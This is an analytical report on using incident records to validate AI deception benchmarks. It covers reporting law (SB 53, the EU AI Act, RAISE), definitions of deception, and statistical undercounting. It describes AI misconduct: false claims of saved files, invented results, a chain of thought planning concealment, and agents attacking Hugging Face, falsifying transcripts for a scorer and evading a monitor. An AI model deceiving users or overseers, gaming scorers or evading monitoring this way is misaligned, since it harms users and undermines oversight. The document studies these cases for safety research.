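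Mandatory reporting could in principle fix much of this, because a law can impose the same definition and deadline on every company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the first such law in the United States to explicitly cover deception by AI models. It has applied since January 2026 and covers developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

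A legislative analysis, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), sets out four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers have to report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
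- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. That makes it an unusually promising source of outcome data, since many lies by AI systems do no visible damage. It also excludes tests designed to elicit deception, which is useful for the same reason as METR's exclusion.

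But the clause's other conditions make it very narrow. The model has to deceive its developer, so lies to users don't count. That would exclude the four deceptions by chatbots and coding agents described in the previous section, such as Claude Opus 4.6's false claim to have saved some files. It would also exclude most of what MASK tests, such as false statements in a press release.

The catastrophic risk condition excludes many of the remaining cases. The committee's analysis defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. OpenAI's unreleased model that told an agent to hide its cheating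 comes closer to meeting the clause than most published cases, because the cheating took place in training and was hidden from OpenAI. OpenAI could still argue that concealed cheating on a training task does not materially raise catastrophic risk. Developers initially make this judgement themselves, and two companies could reasonably decide differently about the same conduct.

The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because it caused no injury and no damage on that scale, and nothing published suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. Supporters of the bill had wanted it to cover more incidents, but legislators narrowed several categories to events that result in actual harm to meet opponents' objections.

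When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The period starts when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law on the legal site Counsel Stack. In a case like the Australian one, the eight-week delay before OpenAI noticed would not have broken the law, and the report would have been due on 27 August. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police.

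### Why can't researchers use the California reports?

The law exempts these reports from California's Public Records Act, so a researcher can't obtain them by request. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, containing only "anonymized and aggregated information". The report must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

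An industry-wide total doesn't show how many incidents each model had, so researchers can't compare incidents with deception scores model by model. Suppose three models have deception scores of 2%, 10% and 40%, and the yearly report gives a total of 12 incidents. If the models had one, three and eight incidents, the correlation between scores and incidents would be almost +1. If they had eight, three and one, it would be −0.84. Both splits add up to 12, as do others that would give correlations in between.

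A longer series of annual totals would not help much. Five years of totals would give a researcher only five data points for comparing the average score of each year's models with that year's number of incidents. The amount of use, the kinds of task and the quality of monitoring would also have changed over those years.

Even officials who can read the original reports may have trouble telling which model was involved. The law requires the reporting form to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the form to include the model's name or version. A careful developer will presumably give both in the description, but another could comply by referring only to "one of our internal models".

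There also seems to be no public count of the reports developers have filed so far. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially, doesn't give one. The number might be zero, but because the definition is so narrow, that would still be compatible with a great deal of everyday deception.

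### Do the European and New York rules go further?

The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents by the harm they cause. Article 3 covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports.

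This definition has no separate category for deception. If a chatbot lies about a drug interaction and the user falls seriously ill, the incident is reportable, as it would be if the chatbot had made an honest mistake. If the user checks with a pharmacist and comes to no harm, neither the lie nor the mistake is reportable. A count of serious incidents in Europe would therefore depend more on where people use a model than on how honest it is. Reports under the code should, however, include details that California's form lacks, such as the model involved, the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. The AI Office could eventually hold better data than California, but neither the Act nor the code gives outside researchers a right to see it.

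New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have required developers to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor largely replaced this with California's definitions but kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's.

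| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and code of practice | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm | Serious harm of four kinds | Largely as in California |
| Deception that harmed nobody | Only if it subverts the developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk | No separate category | Largely as in California |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |

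The shorter deadline would reduce delays but wouldn't make any more deceptions reportable. A developer subject to all three regimes could comply fully without reporting that its model routinely tells users it has run tests when it hasn't.

### Is the secrecy justified?

There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential, at least for a while. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI explained that anyone could run commands on the server without a password. The agency's staff needed until 15 September to confirm the flaw. If the email had been public on the day it arrived, attackers could have used it before the agency fixed anything. Publishing a report on how a model evaded its developer's monitoring carries the same danger, because others could learn which monitoring to avoid.

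Confidentiality can also make companies more forthcoming. A developer that expects its report to become public will ask its lawyers whether the incident qualifies, and under a definition as flexible as "materially increased" risk, they will often be able to say no. METR's two anonymous cases are modest evidence for this, because the companies that disclosed them did not let METR name them and might have told nobody if they had expected to be named.

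But the security argument supports a delay of weeks or months rather than permanent anonymity. Once the agency has repaired the server, the name of the model that broke in is of little use to an attacker. The argument from candour is harder to answer, because naming a company can still embarrass it after the flaw is fixed. However, this argument matters less for a legal duty than for a voluntary scheme, since a developer that hides a reportable incident is breaking the law. How well the duty works depends on the state's ability to discover hidden incidents, and at present outsiders depend heavily on the companies' cooperation. Two experts write in Common Dreams that, as far as they know, everybody who examined the July attack on Hugging Face did so with OpenAI's consent.

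METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts and search training data for similar behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of an agent's tools for investigators. The systematic logs would be more useful than the in-depth investigations for validating deception scores. A thorough investigation can establish why one serious incident happened, but researchers who want to compare models also need records of ordinary incidents, including repeats.

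Cal OES could also do part of the analysis itself. It could ask developers for the exact model version, match each report to the model's published scores, and release only the resulting correlation. If it published the individual scores without names, readers could still identify the models by looking up the scores in the system cards. This analysis would not require changing the confidentiality of the reports, but it would require a wider definition of what developers must report, because the present one leaves out nearly everything that a test like MASK is supposed to predict.

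## Can a report show that a model deceived rather than made an error?

Even if the law required developers to report every deception, somebody would still have to decide which false statements were deceptions, and this can be hard. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some files, and maintained this when asked to check. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the model had kept the files only in its context window, the text that a model can read at a given moment. The data disappeared when the software compacted the window to make room.

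The user clearly ended up with a false belief. Whether the model deceived the user depends on the definition.

The strictest definition of deception requires an intention to cause a false belief. On this view, the model deceived its user only if it had information that the files were not on disk and claimed they were in order to make the user believe so. If it mistook text in its context window for files it had written to disk, it made an error, even if it repeated the claim.

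Park and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2023, under which deception is the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An investigator using this definition doesn't have to establish what the model meant, but does have to find a pattern. A false claim by Claude Opus 4.6 to have saved a file would count as deception if the model regularly makes such claims because they finish tasks and satisfy users, but a single report can't establish that.

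A 2025 survey of AI deception goes further and requires no intent, only that the system's output leads people to false beliefs. The case of the unsaved files clearly fits this definition, but on a literal reading so do many honest mistakes. Anyone using the definition to count deceptive incidents would need to add a condition, such as that the falsehood benefits the system.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the case under "strategic deception", which they define as misleading someone with untrue information to achieve a misaligned goal. Their summary of the case doesn't identify any such goal. The label may still be correct, but it goes beyond the evidence they give.

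A validation study should define deception the same way as the score it tests. MASK counts a statement as a lie only after checking what the model believes, so an outcome measure that includes many honest mistakes would be a poor test of it.

### What evidence would separate a lie from an error?

Three kinds of evidence would help:

- the model had the true information when it made the false statement;
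- the falsehood served some goal, such as finishing a task or avoiding a complaint;
- the falsehood recurs when someone reruns the situation, and becomes rarer when it would no longer serve the goal.

Recurrence alone doesn't show deception, because a confused model can make the same mistake every time. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that whining changes what its owner believes, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. Smith and colleagues call this habit "conditioned" deception, and reserve "complex" or "tactical" deception for acts chosen for their effect on someone else's mind.

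The same test would work on the unsaved files. Suppose a developer restores the session to just before the user's question and reruns it 200 times. In 100 runs the user is about to open the folder, and in the other 100 they are about to log off for the week. If the model falsely claims to have saved the files in 60 runs of each group, the likely cause is confusion or habit. If it makes the false claim in 10 runs when the user is about to look and 60 when they aren't, the claim depends on the chance of being caught, which is hard to explain as a mistake.

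How much of this evidence is available depends on who is reporting.

| | User's screenshot | Full log | Developer's investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had the true information | Only if the relevant output is in the picture | Usually, from the commands it ran and the results it received | Yes, and the developer can also question the same model neutrally |
| The falsehood served a goal | Rarely, beyond what the user suspects | Partly, from the instructions and what followed | More fully, because training records may show what the developer rewarded |
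| The falsehood recurs and varies with the circumstances | No | Only if someone can replay the log on the same model | Yes, if the developer has kept the model and its settings |

A screenshot can therefore prove that a model said something false, but it seldom shows why. A log would show whether Claude Opus 4.6 tried to write the files. If it had tried and received an error message, the evidence that it lied would be much stronger than if it had never tried.

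Normally, only the developer can trace the behaviour back to training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish whether an agent took active steps to deceive people and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Nobody will investigate hundreds of small lies about saved files this thoroughly, so most entries in a large record will have to rest on weaker evidence.

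### Why are confessions and chains of thought weak evidence?

In several of the Observatory's cases, the model admits everything when the user confronts it. One AI system presented invented results for a trading strategy, including win rates and profits, and later explained that it had done so "to sound authoritative". A log would be enough to establish that the results were false, since it would show that no test ever ran. But the admission is the only evidence of the motive, and it is poor evidence.

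A model produces a confession as it does any other reply, as a plausible continuation of the conversation. By then the user has accused it, often angrily. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so the model is likely to apologize and give a human-sounding motive whether its original claim was a lie or a mistake. It also has no dependable record of how it produced its earlier answer, so its explanation may be a reconstruction from the same text that the user can read.

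A model's confession can be some evidence that it lied. When Ren and colleagues stopped pressuring GPT-4o and asked whether it had told the truth, its replies mostly matched their labels. But they asked without accusing it, and they had separate evidence of what it believed. As a control for the Observatory's cases, researchers could accuse the same models of lying in sessions where the models had told the truth. If the models often confessed there too, researchers could disregard the confessions in the Observatory's cases.

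The chain of thought has one advantage over a confession, because the model writes it before the answer, when nobody has accused it of anything. In one of the Observatory's cases, Gemini mentioned that a user had worked with a software tool called Alembic, a fact it had taken from stored personal information. When the user asked how it knew, its chain of thought contained a plan to conceal the source, and its answer said it had logically inferred this. The false answer matches the written plan, which makes the evidence of deception stronger than in the case of the unsaved files.

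Even so, the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The hint often changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases. Conversely, Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that reasoning that sounds like scheming may not indicate real scheming. They advise more caution with incidents that rest mainly on a chain of thought than with those based on observable actions. Users also may not see the original reasoning. Claude's interface, for example, shows them a summary written by another model.

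Smith and colleagues are more favourable and consider it sound to label deception from the chain of thought in current models, although they doubt that this will remain a complete solution. That seems reasonable for cases like Gemini's, where an explicit plan to mislead comes just before the misleading answer. Treating an innocent-looking chain of thought as proof of honesty is much riskier, because the hint experiments show how much the written reasoning can leave out.

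### How does the Observatory draw the line?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues knew that many apparent lies would be errors and tried to exclude them. They instructed the grading model to "default to mundane error" when in doubt, and to give the lower score when unsure between two.

On the scale from 0 to 9, a clear mistake or hallucination scores 1. A post scores 3 if an innocent explanation is at least as plausible as scheming, and 4 if the behaviour is unusual but an innocent explanation remains plausible. The passing score of 5 requires clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that is more plausible than an innocent one. A score of 7 requires behaviour that is clearly not a mundane error and would concern a sceptical expert.

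The passing score is thus close to the standard of proof in a civil court, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. Even if the grader applied the rule perfectly, a substantial minority of these could be errors by the model rather than deception.

To check the grading, two experts scored 52 posts, and nine language models then scored the same posts three times each. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

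weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the scores, so a four-point difference weighs 16 times as much as a one-point difference. The two experts reached 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine models, reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus, which was usually the average of their two scores. Four models fell in the "substantial" band of agreement (0.61 to 0.80), four were "moderate" and one was "fair".

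These figures are respectable but less reassuring than they look. If one expert gives a post 4 and the other gives it 5, kappa barely falls, yet only one of them has counted the post as an incident. Most of the incidents are at this boundary. The researchers also assembled the 52 posts from clear examples of each behaviour and posts with no evidence of any, which are easier to agree on than borderline cases. The model's higher figure doesn't mean that it judges better than a human expert. An average of two people's scores is a steadier target than one person's, and the researchers picked the model because it did best on these same posts.

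The graders' agreement also isn't evidence that they were right. The experts and the grading model saw the same post and images, and none of them could inspect the session behind it. If a screenshot makes a model's error look like deception, all three graders can agree and still be wrong.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues admit that the more severe harms in their data are difficult to attribute to strategic scheming. In one case, a user told Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted the contents of an entire drive, including years of photographs. In another, someone asked for a small sum from an agent that managed a cryptocurrency fund and received tokens worth about $270,000. Both cases are at least as easy to explain by incompetence as by scheming, since the coding tool could have misread the instruction and the fund's agent could have been easy to manipulate. A researcher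 who kept only the most harmful incidents to improve the data could therefore end up with a larger share of errors.

### Are researchers reading intent into the behaviour?

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the Observatory's funder, the UK AI Security Institute, think that research on scheming is repeating a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach apes human language. Those researchers tended to write down the most impressive signs without working out how often they might occur by chance. For example, when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, observers took this as a new phrase.

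The psychologist Herb Terrace was at first enthusiastic about teaching apes sign language. He then recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs in which it repeatedly asked for an orange. The evidence fitted a more mundane explanation, that the apes had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted.

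Incident reports have much the same problems. People post the AI behaviour that shocks them, not the thousands of sessions in which the same model did nothing odd. Their questions may also prompt the admissions they share. And the unsaved files have a possible mundane explanation much like Nim's, that training had taught the model to report success at the end of a task whatever had happened. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to state such alternatives in advance, include control conditions, rely less on anecdotes and avoid unwarranted language about what a model thinks or wants. They don't rule out that AI systems scheme, but they argue that the methods used so far are too weak to support strong conclusions either way.

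One such criticism is that experimenters build artificial situations that push models into bad behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that the Observatory's incidents arose in normal use, and argue that they provide preliminary evidence of propensity because nobody had set out to elicit the behaviour. This is a good reply to the charge of artificiality, but it doesn't address the criticisms about anecdotes and missing controls. The Observatory is weaker on those points than a laboratory, which can at least run the same scenario with and without a reason to lie. The researchers concede that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred", and that it is hard to be conclusive about any single incident.

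Smith and colleagues argue that better experiments would not remove the problem entirely. They discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a copy of itself that made the lending decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its bias or acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Even a complete log of the summaries would not, on its own, show which.

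One way to avoid this problem is to count only statements that the model itself represents as false, without trying to establish intent. Smith and colleagues think this helps but expect similar difficulties, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes. It would still be an improvement for incident reports, because an investigator with a log can often show that an agent received a failed test result and then reported a pass, even if nobody can say why. Misreporting a result in this way is also closer to what MASK measures than "scheming" is.

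### What could METR establish about the attack on Hugging Face?

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face is far better documented than any case on X. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

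OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an estimated 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR used AI agents to tag the apparent motives of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. They tagged 97 as interested in how the test would be scored, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in gaining wider access to shared systems or credentials, and only 21 in helping other agents. Participants received almost four tags each on average. Understanding the scoring was tagged as the main motive for about 60 of the 100. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

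The transcripts largely rule out the possibility that the agents simply misunderstood their instructions. In the samples that METR examined, agents often wrote that their actions were not an intended part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised access only to the test's own server. Another noted that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

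But an agent can knowingly break a rule without deceiving anyone. The clearest deceptive aim in the transcripts was to fool an automated scorer. The agents believed it would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task properly, and at least 20% of them showed a clear interest in falsifying those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, although those METR found were small and obvious tests. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts.

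This part of the case is hard to classify because many of the agents were working to mislead a reader who didn't exist. It counts as deception only if an attempt to cause a false belief is enough, even when no one ends up with one.

METR found much less evidence that agents tried to deceive people. Its searches found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by humans. In the strongest examples, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they submitted to Hugging Face. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none did. Their silence let the attack continue, but the reasons METR describes, such as that reporting wasn't part of their task, don't suggest a plan to mislead anyone.

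All of this evidence depends heavily on chains of thought, which have the weaknesses described above, although the agents' actions fit what they wrote. It also depends on AI analysts, because METR had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summary of one of the misleading descriptions sent to Hugging Face did not make clear that the act was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another AI analyst suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR could not rule out that it lied in its analysis.

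The investigators also couldn't rerun the situation. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack, so METR couldn't question it or vary the circumstances. Hundreds of agents behaved alike, but they were reading each other's messages, so their behavior can't substitute for independent reruns. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in. METR couldn't test this because the agreed scope excluded causes in training. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

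OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It limited the report to 30 raw chain-of-thought excerpts, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR stands by its conclusions and says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* nevertheless called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral investigator with full access and editorial independence. Better access would help with the training question, but investigators still could not rerun the main model unless OpenAI also restored it.

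### What happens when errors are counted as lies?

Six days with the raw transcripts left this much unresolved, so a record built from screenshots will contain errors labelled as deceptions. Weaker models make more mistakes for people to misread as lies, which can distort a comparison of models. The distortion would be small if every model had the same number of mislabelled errors.

Suppose a record contains 100 "deceptions" by four equally used models, and 40 are really errors. Suppose also that the more capable models lie somewhat more often. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern on MASK for models trained with more computing power.

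| | Real deceptions | Errors recorded as deceptions | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (weakest) | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| Model B | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Model C | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Model D (strongest) | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Model D deceives most often but has the lowest recorded count. Across the four models, the recorded count has a correlation of −0.97 with real deceptions and more than +0.99 with errors. If a deception score predicted real deceptions perfectly, models with higher scores would therefore tend to have lower recorded counts, and the score would appear to be wrong. Differences in the count mainly reflect how often the models make errors, even though most of the recorded entries are genuine.

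This happens because the errors vary more between models than the deceptions do, from 3 to 19 compared with 12 to 18. In general:

covariance of count and deceptions = variance of deceptions + covariance of deceptions and errors

Covariance always has the same sign as correlation. In the example, the variance of deceptions is 5 and their covariance with errors is −13.5, so their covariance with the total counts is −8.5 and the correlation is negative. If each model had 10 recorded errors instead, the covariance with errors would be zero, and the total counts would be 22, 24, 26 and 28, which would rank the models perfectly by number of deceptions.

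The bias could also go in the opposite direction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect innocent explanations to become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as models improve. A grader who follows that reasoning might record the same false claim as an error if a weak model made it but as a lie if a strong model did, so the count of lies would rise with a model's reputation for competence.

To correct for this, a researcher has to use each model's own share of errors, which is 61% for Model A and 14% for Model D. Removing the average share of 40% from every count would leave Model A with 18.6 and Model D with 12.6, still in the wrong order. To estimate each model's share, someone would have to check a sample of its cases against the full logs. Users and developers hold most of those logs.

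## How many deceptions go unreported?

Checking entries against full logs would remove errors wrongly recorded as lies, but it would not find unrecorded lies, which probably far outnumber the recorded ones.

### How does a lie get into a database?

*A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six successive filters that an incident must pass through to reach a public incident database. Suppose a coding agent falsely tells users 10,000 times that it has run their program's tests. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the lies that passed the previous filter.

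| Filter | What has to happen | Chance | Lies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The user finds out that the tests never ran | 20% | 2,000 |
| Attribution | The user blames the agent, not their own setup | 50% | 1,000 |
| Recording | Someone keeps the session or a screenshot | 50% | 500 |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | 10% | 50 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 20% | 10 |
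| Scope | The event fits the database's definition of an incident | 50% | 5 |

None of these chances is tiny, but only five lies in 10,000 become entries, a recording share of 0.05%.

Real users can fail to report a deception for many reasons. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that professional developers often can't share transcripts because of confidentiality, and less technical users may not realise that anything noteworthy has happened. They conclude that the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, but that nobody can tell by how much without AI developers' internal monitoring data.

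The AI Incident Database depends on a few people for most of its reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most people who submit reports do so only once, while a handful have submitted hundreds. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors who sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of the submitters who corresponded with the database send in articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. A lie that nobody in this small group reads about probably won't be recorded.

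Small disadvantages at each filter also multiply. If one model's lies are a fifth less likely than another's to pass each of the six filters, the share of its lies that gets recorded is 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the other's. Language could cause such a gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A Chinese model that lies to its users in Chinese may therefore look more honest than an American one that lies equally often in English.

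### How complete are the records of things that are easier to see?

Nobody knows what share of deceptions is recorded. Self-driving cars offer a rough comparison, because American companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whether or not the press covers them.

Mengesha and colleagues found four matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and four for 2025. The agency's own figures were 526 and 975 reported incidents, so the database had one entry for every 132 incidents in 2024 and one for every 244 in 2025. These ratios only approximate the share of incidents recorded, since an entry can cover several crashes. But reported incidents rose by 85% while entries stayed the same, so a researcher who had only the database would have missed the increase.

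The monthly counts don't match well either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the database's monthly count of self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires within ten days, and found a correlation of 0.123. Late news coverage doesn't explain this, because shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to only 0.199, which was not statistically significant. Some of the mismatch may come from scope, as the database series appears to include Teslas and crashes outside California, but the correlation is still low for events as visible as car crashes.

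Private conversations are much harder to observe. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in an American user. They found 17 for 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The two numbers measure different things, since OpenAI's figure isn't limited to Americans and ChatGPT may have responded well to most of these people. But if it had responded badly to one in 1,000, that would be about 1,200 people in a week.

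### Why might a better liar have a cleaner record?

A deception works only if the person deceived doesn't notice it, so the chance of detection depends on the model's skill. A car crash, by contrast, is equally visible however well the car drives the rest of the time.

Suppose a clumsy model claims that all the tests have passed, and the program then fails to start. The user finds out within a minute. A more skilful model might invent a believable test log for a program that happens to work, and the user may never learn that the log is false. If the more skilful model also lies more often, the record can put the two in the wrong order:

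| | Deceptions per million sessions | Recording share | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Model B | 300 | 5% | 15 |

Model B deceives three times as often as Model A but has fewer recorded cases, because the share of deceptions that gets recorded is four times as high for Model A. This reversal happens whenever the recorded shares differ by a larger factor than the deception rates.

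Some indirect evidence suggests that subtle behaviour escapes the record. In laboratory experiments, models often left the real basis for an answer out of their chains of thought. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of this among their 698 incidents, and suggest that it may be too subtle for people to notice outside an experiment. Since experimenters find the behaviour so readily, it probably occurs at least sometimes in ordinary use.

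Retraining could reduce the share of deceptions that users notice. Suppose that users notice 20 of a model's 100 deceptions and that its developer uses their complaints to eliminate 15 of those 20, while the 80 that nobody noticed remain. Noticed deceptions fall by 75%, but the total falls by only 15%.

People who discover a sophisticated deception may be more likely to publish it, because it makes a better story. But this effect would have to be large to make up for poor detection. If users notice Model B's deceptions an eighth as often as Model A's but report the ones they notice twice as often, Model B's recording share is still only a quarter of Model A's. Nobody seems to have measured how the recording share changes with a model's skill, so the size of the problem remains a guess.

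### Can two incomplete lists reveal what both have missed?

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers have missed. They treat two registers as the two catches:

estimated total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) ÷ cases on both lists

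Suppose list 1 has 60 deceptions, list 2 has 40, and six appear on both. List 1 contains six of the 40 cases on list 2, or 15%. If it also contains 15% of all deceptions, the total is 60 ÷ 0.15 = 400. The two lists together hold 94 different cases, so 306 would be missing from both.

The calculation works only if cases on list 2 are no more likely than other cases to be on list 1. AI incident databases almost certainly don't meet this condition. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many of their sources, and both rely mainly on news reports.

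Suppose there are 400 deceptions, but only 100 get any publicity, and both lists draw only on those 100. If list 1 includes 60 of them and list 2 includes 40, they will share 24 on average, and the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100. That is the correct number of publicised deceptions, but it leaves out the other 300.

Giving the other 300 a small chance of being listed barely improves the estimate. If list 1 contains 50 publicised cases and 10 others, and list 2 contains 35 and five, the lists will share about 17.7 cases on average. The estimate rises to about 136, still only about a third of the true number.

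The estimate also depends on an analyst recognising when two entries describe the same event, which is hard if one names Claude Code and the other mentions only "an AI agent". Missing three of the six matches in the original example would raise the estimate from 400 to 800. The OECD's software may also treat articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. Chance matters too when there are so few matches, since a seventh would lower the estimate to 343.

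The method can still be useful when several sources observe the same kind of event in different ways. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses the overlap between reporting systems' records to estimate how many fatal incidents they all missed. With three or more sources, statisticians can allow for some of the dependence between them, but they still need an assumption about events that no source could have recorded. A shipwreck that one system misses may leave survivors or bodies for another to find, whereas a lie that nobody notices leaves no trace outside the session and the developer's logs.

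Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They rightly don't attempt an estimate, and warn that the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found, because their sources overlap and aren't random samples.

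The Loss of Control Observatory and the AI Incident Database differ more in their sources, but the cases they share include the Matplotlib post and the 13-hour Amazon outage, which were both widely publicised. The two lists can hardly be compared on deception in particular, because none of the database's 365 recent titles is about a model deceiving its own user.

### What can a researcher conclude without knowing how many are missing?

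A researcher can assume a range for the share of deceptions that get recorded, rather than guess a single figure, and work out every result compatible with that range. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for data with missing or selected observations. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using them with incident databases to test its model of automation risk.

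Suppose three equally used models have recorded deceptions that rise exactly in line with their deception scores, and that anywhere from 5% to 20% of each model's deceptions are recorded. Dividing a model's recorded count by the share recorded gives its real number of deceptions.

| | Deception score | Recorded | Real number if every share is 10% | Real number if the shares differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
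| Model P | 10% | 10 | 100 | 200 (share of 5%) |
| Model Q | 20% | 20 | 200 | 175 (share of 11.4%) |
| Model R | 30% | 30 | 300 | 150 (share of 20%) |
| Correlation with score | | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The true correlation could be anything from +1 to −1, even though the test looks perfect on the recorded counts. Adding more incidents of the same kind would not narrow the range.

Knowing more precisely what share of each model's deceptions gets recorded would narrow the range of possible correlations. If a researcher could show that every share lies between 10% and 15%, the true correlation would have to be at least 0.87. If two models are used equally, the one with more recorded deceptions must deceive more when the ratio of their counts is larger than the ratio of the highest possible share to the lowest. Models A and B have counts of 20 and 15, a ratio of 1.33. To rank them, a researcher would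 have to know that the highest possible share is less than 1.33 times the lowest.

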